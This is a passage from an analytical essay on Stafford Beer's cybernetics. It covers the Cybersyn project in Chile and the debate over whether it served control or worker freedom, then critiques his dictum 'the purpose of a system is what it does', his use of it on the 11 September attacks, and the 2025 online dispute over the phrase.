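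The telex network was the only part that the government used regularly. Sources usually say it had 500 machines, but they disagree, and there may have been far fewer. Its main test came in October 1972, when lorry and shop owners went on strike and threatened to cut off supplies. Fernando Flores, the official who had invited Beer to Chile, set up an emergency centre next to the telex room, and within a day the network was carrying about 2,000 messages daily. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at the time, recalled that it helped the government to supply Santiago using only about 200 lorries. According to Beer, a senior minister said that without these tools the government would have fallen on the night of 17 October.

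That account comes from people who had worked on the project or depended on it, and nobody can know what would have happened without the network. The basic story is still credible, because a government short of lorries gains a lot from knowing where they are, and telex could provide that information within hours. This supports Beer's belief in fast information, but it is weak evidence for the rest of his design, because two of his colleagues sorted the many messages and Cyberstride played no obvious part.

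### Control or freedom

In February 1973 Beer gave a public lecture in Brighton on his work in Chile. John Adams, who reviewed the lecture, called the system "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny". He wrote that it worked for worker and minister as it would for a dog and its trainer. Patrick Rivett later asked who controls the controller. Peter Checkland objected that Beer's supposedly autonomous units have only as much freedom as the cohesion of the whole allows.

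Werner Ulrich argued in 1981 that Beer's model offers intrinsic control but extrinsic motivation, meaning that the parts regulate themselves, but towards goals they have not chosen. This is also true of the weather vane. Ulrich concluded that Cybersyn would help workers become better tools of production but do little to make the workplace democratic.

Beer defended the system by saying he had designed it to protect autonomy, and several details support this. Warnings went first to the factory concerned. Higher levels normally received only combined figures, so a minister would not see the daily output of a particular machine. A factory could add its own measure for the computer to monitor without telling anyone what it represented. Beer saw that the automatic second warning "could become oppressive", so he wanted the workers to agree to the recovery times. Allende had also asked him for a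 system that would decentralise power and let workers participate.

Beer had instructed the engineers to consult the workers, but he found that they did not always do so. He thought many Chilean professionals were inclined to talk down to workers.

Thomas defends the system differently. He borrows the philosopher A. J. Ayer's idea that a person's freedom is like a space to play in, which can differ in how many obstacles it contains, how large it is and who fixed its boundaries. Thomas thinks the critics looked only at the boundaries. Allende's coalition estimated that half of Chile's children under fifteen were malnourished and half a million families were homeless, so higher production would have enlarged the space for many people. This is a good answer to Ulrich's dismissal of mere productivity, but it does not establish whether the workers would have had any say over the boundaries, which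 was Ulrich's main point.

Thomas also argues that the model is free of values, so nobody can blame it for how people use it. If so, nobody can credit it with protecting autonomy either. Thomas therefore has to rely on the people in charge, and he points out that Allende had spent decades in democratic politics. But Allende's character could protect the workers only while he was president, and the equipment might have remained after he left office.

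Much of the protection depended on settings that a later government could have changed. A ministry could have received every factory's alarms immediately just by cutting all recovery times to zero. Raúl Espejo, who managed the project in Chile, has said that a coercive Cybersyn would have been a different project. But it could have used the same telex machines and nearly the same program.

Beer knew this, and in April 1973 he warned his colleagues that if the government took his invention apart and kept only some of the tools, they could become "instruments of oppression". That July the political opposition sent him messages praising Cybersyn as the best project of Allende's presidency and saying that Allende's successor would continue it without the "nonsense" about worker participation. The officers who seized power in September abandoned the project and destroyed the operations room.

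## Purpose and variety applied to 11 September 2001

Beer's argument about the attacks on New York rests on the lecture's best-known sentence, "the purpose of a system is what it does", often shortened to POSIWID. Beer called it a basic dictum and said that it "stands for bald fact". He thought a system's observed results were a better starting point for understanding it than the usual assumptions of good intentions, prejudices about what to expect, moral judgements or ignorance of the circumstances.

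Suppose a company has safety posters in every corridor and an accident in the workshop every week. An investigator who starts from the posters will probably look for careless workers, while one who starts from the accidents may notice that the company pays bonuses for speed. The dictum is good advice here, whether or not anybody at the company wanted the accidents.

### Spare parts and a Welsh railway

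Beer had already used the sentence in his book *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), with two examples from his own life. In one, a car company supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops. This was so slow that other parts of Beer's car failed before his local garage could finish the first repair. He guessed that the company saw this as a way to minimize the capital tied up in stock, but to him as a customer it was a system for not supplying spare parts.

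The other example was his journey from west Wales, where he lived forty miles from a mainline station. To reach the station he had to take a small diesel train that was noisy with tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail, and that the purpose of the diesel train was to stop him working or smoking on the way.

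Beer admitted that these conclusions might be absurd, but he thought they supported the serious point that the observer imputes a purpose to a system. Harish (2022), in *A Constructivist’s View of POSIWID*, quotes Beer's rule that a good observer imputes a system's purpose "from its actions and thus from the resultant state". In a version of the essay for *Quality Digest*, Harish adds that observers also choose the variables that make up the system, so its boundaries depend on the observer.

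This is hard to reconcile with the "bald fact" of 2001, because if the company and the customer can impute different purposes to the same supply of parts, neither purpose is a bald fact. The two statements are compatible only if the fact is the result and the purpose is somebody's interpretation of it. The company and the customer can agree on how many weeks a part takes to arrive and still disagree about what the system is for. But on that reading, the dictum is only a guide to where to look for evidence of the purpose, not a way to establish what the purpose is. Beer used the stronger wording in Valladolid, and his argument about the attacks depended on it.

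### The argument about the attacks

Beer's reasoning has four steps:

1. The response to the attacks allowed opponents of the United States to proclaim a holy war.
2. It is safest to assume that this was the attackers' objective.
3. Guarding against an endless range of unspecified threats cannot work, because the defenders lack requisite variety.
4. The United States and its allies must therefore deal with the causes, which for Beer included the failure to act on the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the debts of poor countries, and the deaths of children.

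The opening claim needs some qualification, because Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, had already called for a holy war against the Americans in 1996 and 1998. The American response, which included the bombing of Afghanistan from 7 October 2001, did not create that call, though it could give it a much larger audience.

Beer then infers somebody's intention from an effect, and the dictum is a poor guide here. The effect required a response from Washington as well as the attacks. If results reveal purposes, the purpose of the American response was to help al-Qaeda proclaim a holy war, which is absurd. The attacks also closed the New York Stock Exchange for several days and grounded civil aircraft across the United States, so an observer needs some further reason to pick out the holy war as the objective.

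The word "safest" makes the claim a precaution, which is easier to defend. A chess player whose opponent leaves a piece unprotected is wise to suspect a trap before taking it. But a mistaken precaution can also do harm. If the attackers had expected the United States to give way, a mild response might have encouraged them to attack again.

Later evidence about what the attack's planners expected is mixed. In an October 2004 video, bin Laden boasted that it was easy to provoke the American government and that he meant to bleed the country into bankruptcy. That supports Beer, although by then it suited bin Laden to claim he had planned what happened. Nelly Lahoud, who studied the papers that American forces took from his house in 2011, found that he had not expected a war and had hoped the American public would take to the streets and demand a withdrawal from Muslim countries. If she is right,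 Beer inferred the wrong objective from a real effect.

Beer's argument about defence is stronger. An attacker needs only one unprotected target, whereas the defender has thousands to protect and doesn't know which will be attacked next. But one response can deal with many threats. A locked cockpit door keeps a hijacker out whatever he plans to do with the aircraft. Beer's own plan for protecting a computer relied on the same idea. Such defences can't prevent every attack, but they can make attacks rarer and less deadly, so the lack of requisite variety is a reason to add other measures, not to give up on guarding.

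The last step relies on political judgement that cybernetics does not supply. Ashby's law implies that a defender who cannot match every threat should try to reduce the number of threats. Cancelling debts might do that, but so might arresting the planners, freezing their bank accounts, destroying their training camps or withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia. The law does not rank these measures, so Beer chose among them according to his view of what was wrong with the world.

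Little evidence suggests that the causes Beer chose were the causes of these attacks. Bin Laden's main complaints in 1998 were the American troops in Arabia, the treatment of Iraq, and support for Israel. Fifteen of the nineteen hijackers were citizens of Saudi Arabia, which was not one of the poor, indebted countries Beer had in mind. A letter attributed to bin Laden does mention Kyoto, but it dates from November 2002, a year after the attacks, and Kyoto is one of many grievances in it, along with gambling.

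### Debt and child deaths

Beer's figure of 40,000 child deaths a day was out of date. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated at the time that just under 11 million children died before the age of five in 2000, or about 30,000 a day. Including older children would account for only part of the difference. UNICEF had used the figure of 40,000 in the early 1980s, when it was about right, and campaigners went on repeating it. Later estimates for 2000 are lower, at around 27,000 a day.

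The correction barely weakens his moral point. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people. Even on the lowest of these estimates, about nine times as many young children died every day, many of them from diseases that cheap treatment could have prevented or cured. Those deaths are reason enough to act, even if preventing them would not have stopped any of the hijackers.

Interest on their debts also burdened poor countries, but the burden did not fall mainly where the children were dying. According to World Bank data, developing countries paid more than 100 billion dollars in interest in 2000, about twice what rich governments gave in aid. Middle-income countries such as Brazil and Argentina paid much of this. Sub-Saharan Africa, which had the highest child mortality, received considerably more in aid than it paid in interest, although repaying the principal used up much of the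 difference. Debt relief could free money for clinics in the poorest countries, but far less than the total interest paid by all developing countries.

### Leonard's version

Allenna Leonard, Beer's partner and then president of the American Society for Cybernetics, wrote her own analysis, *After the cataclysm* (openDemocracy), soon after the attacks. Like Beer, she applied Ashby's law to terrorism, but she did not use his dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does. She asked policymakers to think hard about the "unintended effects" of their actions around the world, a phrase that makes little sense under that dictum.

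Leonard's use of variety is more specific than Beer's. She argued that international controls mostly act on governments, on the dangerously wrong assumption that governments can contain the variety of their populations. Many governments had factions they could not risk opposing and areas their laws did not reach. When President Bush told other countries that they were either with the United States or with the terrorists, he left them only two responses, which gave a government with a divided population no room to manoeuvre.

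She also feared that the United States was charging into a trap, though she did not base this on a theory of what the attackers wanted. She quoted the British systems thinker Geoffrey Vickers, who observed that a trap depends on the nature of the creature it catches. A lobster pot holds a lobster because of how lobsters move and think, but a man would see the way out. Similarly, thinking of the response as a "war" could mislead a government into looking for a chain of command, a tangible goal and somebody with authority to surrender.

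Leonard warned of positive feedback, in which each side's retaliation increases the other's. She proposed countering it by cutting off the terrorists' money, prosecuting individuals, increasing security and helping poor countries meet basic needs. These proposals combine ordinary protection with the attention to causes that Beer wanted. Leonard's case is the sounder of the two, because retaliation can escalate a conflict whether or not anybody planned it.

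### The dispute of 2025

The dictum later became popular well outside management. In *Systems*, the technology writer Anil Dash (2024) advised readers to start by assuming that a system's results are "precisely what it was designed to do", whether or not they like them. Dash's advice goes further than Beer's examples from 1979, since nobody designed the Welsh railway to stop Beer smoking.

In April 2025, the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked the phrase on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that if it were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. An organisation can fall short of its purpose because the task is hard, as the hospital does, or do things that are no part of its purpose, as the buses do. Alexander added that the phrase also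 implies that an army that loses a war existed in order to lose, and that such armies only ever fight armies whose purpose is to win.

Some readers replied that Beer had made a more modest claim, that there is no point in saying a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. Alexander rejected this version too, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. His example was Iran's intelligence service, which had repeatedly failed to stop Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. An observer who assumes that the service is trying to stop this can predict that it will question security staff and intercept Israeli messages. Without that assumption, the observer has no reason to expect espionage rather than an unrelated activity such as gardening.

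Another reader doubted that Alexander's prediction would be the best one, because the service might mainly suppress dissent and give jobs to supporters of the regime, with Israeli spies a distant concern. A comment about a cat in the same discussion on Astral Codex Ten illustrates one way to settle such a question. If the owner keeps feeding the cat generously while mice chew holes in the bags of rice, catching mice cannot be the main reason for having the cat, because an owner who cared about the mice would change something.

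Cybernetics had a similar account of purpose long before Beer's dictum. In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, whose work on tremor and gun-aiming had helped to start the field, defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed towards a goal. They were most interested in the kind that uses feedback to reduce the remaining error. In the earlier example of the steersman, his ship meets a current faster than itself and drifts out to sea, so the dictum makes drifting his purpose. But he turns the bow back towards the light each time a gust turns it away, and anyone who watches him for an hour can see where he is trying to go.

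The same test applies to the buses. If new engines halved the emissions, nobody would send out empty buses to bring them back up, but a manager does send a replacement when a bus breaks down. The test is still based on behaviour, which is consistent with Beer's distrust of official statements. But it identifies a system's purpose by the departures the system corrects, while the dictum treats whatever the system produces as its goal. Beer's own account of control is therefore a better guide to purpose than his dictum.

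The test is harder to apply to an organisation than to a ship, because different people in an organisation correct different things. Alexander made a similar point about housing, in reply to a reader who had argued that his government must want high house prices because prices kept rising. Alexander said that many groups push prices up for different reasons, including residents who like a quiet suburb and environmentalists who want to protect open land. An office for affordable housing may do its job reasonably well while all these groups work against it. Calling high prices the purpose of "the system" leaves unclear which system is meant and whose purpose it is.

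### When the dictum helps

Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, defended the phrase for a narrower class of cases. He distinguished the goals of individuals from the purposes of systems, and argued that a system's founders, leaders and staff may all have different goals. He thought the phrase works when an organisation's incentives produce the result, but not when the task is simply hard. If a civil service says it exists to drive rapid change but rewards caution, its behaviour is a better guide to its purpose. A cancer hospital, by contrast, could not cure everybody even with a perfect structure.

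This answers Alexander's examples, but to know whether Reddy's condition holds, an observer must already know why the result occurs, and by then he hardly needs the dictum. The dictum can still prompt him to look at incentives he might have overlooked.

Alexander accepted that people should consider a hidden purpose when an organisation keeps failing and nobody changes it. He objected to a slogan that makes this sound like the only explanation, and he thought most people who used it were pushing others from a balanced view into paranoia. He also agreed that it makes sense to infer purpose from behaviour in systems that nobody designed. A reader named Rob was more sympathetic to the slogan's origins. He suggested that Beer, as a consultant, would have met clients who defended a failing system by repeating what it was for, and that the slogan was a good way to stop them. That seems plausible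 and would explain the blunt wording. Rob also argued that anyone who continues a system with known results has accepted those results as its real purpose. But a hospital that continues to treat cancer has accepted that some patients will die, and their deaths are still not its purpose.

The software engineer Nelson Elhage suggested in April 2025 that the two sides were often defending different claims. One is advice to study what a system does, whatever anybody intends or believes about it. An engineer tracing a fault, for instance, needs to know whether a component really records each message or is only supposed to. The other claim is that persistent harm is evidence of hidden intent. Elhage considered the advice useful but almost a truism, and the inference about intent a rule of thumb that people can easily overuse. He thought Beer's words at Valladolid were closer to the advice. That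 is true of the passage where Beer explains the dictum and warns against moral judgement, but not of his use of the dictum on the attacks, where he inferred an objective directly from a result.

In Squishy Computer's *POSIWID* (2026), Gordon Brander argued that purposes arise within a system through feedback, and that the purpose of any system subject to selection becomes to survive and propagate. In his example, the purpose of wheat is to make more wheat, and the farmer's grain is a by-product. This fits wild grasses better than wheat. Early farmers sowed seed from plants that held on to their ripe grain, so human purposes helped to shape the plant. Organisations can also pursue something other than their own survival. For example, the staff of the international campaign against smallpox wound it up after it succeeded.

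Brander soon doubts whether "purpose" is the right word for any of this. More usefully, he suggests that people who apply the dictum to others should also ask what their own judgement does. Someone who declares that the police exist to intimidate the public may gain his friends' approval without learning anything about the police.

Elhage advises starting from what a system does and treating its official purpose as one more claim to check. This is the version of the dictum that survives these objections. Finding out what the system is for then takes further evidence, such as what it corrects, what its incentives reward, and what the people in charge say in private. Beer could have argued on this basis that if the American response to the attacks was winning supporters for a holy war, that was a reason to reconsider it, whatever bin Laden had intended.
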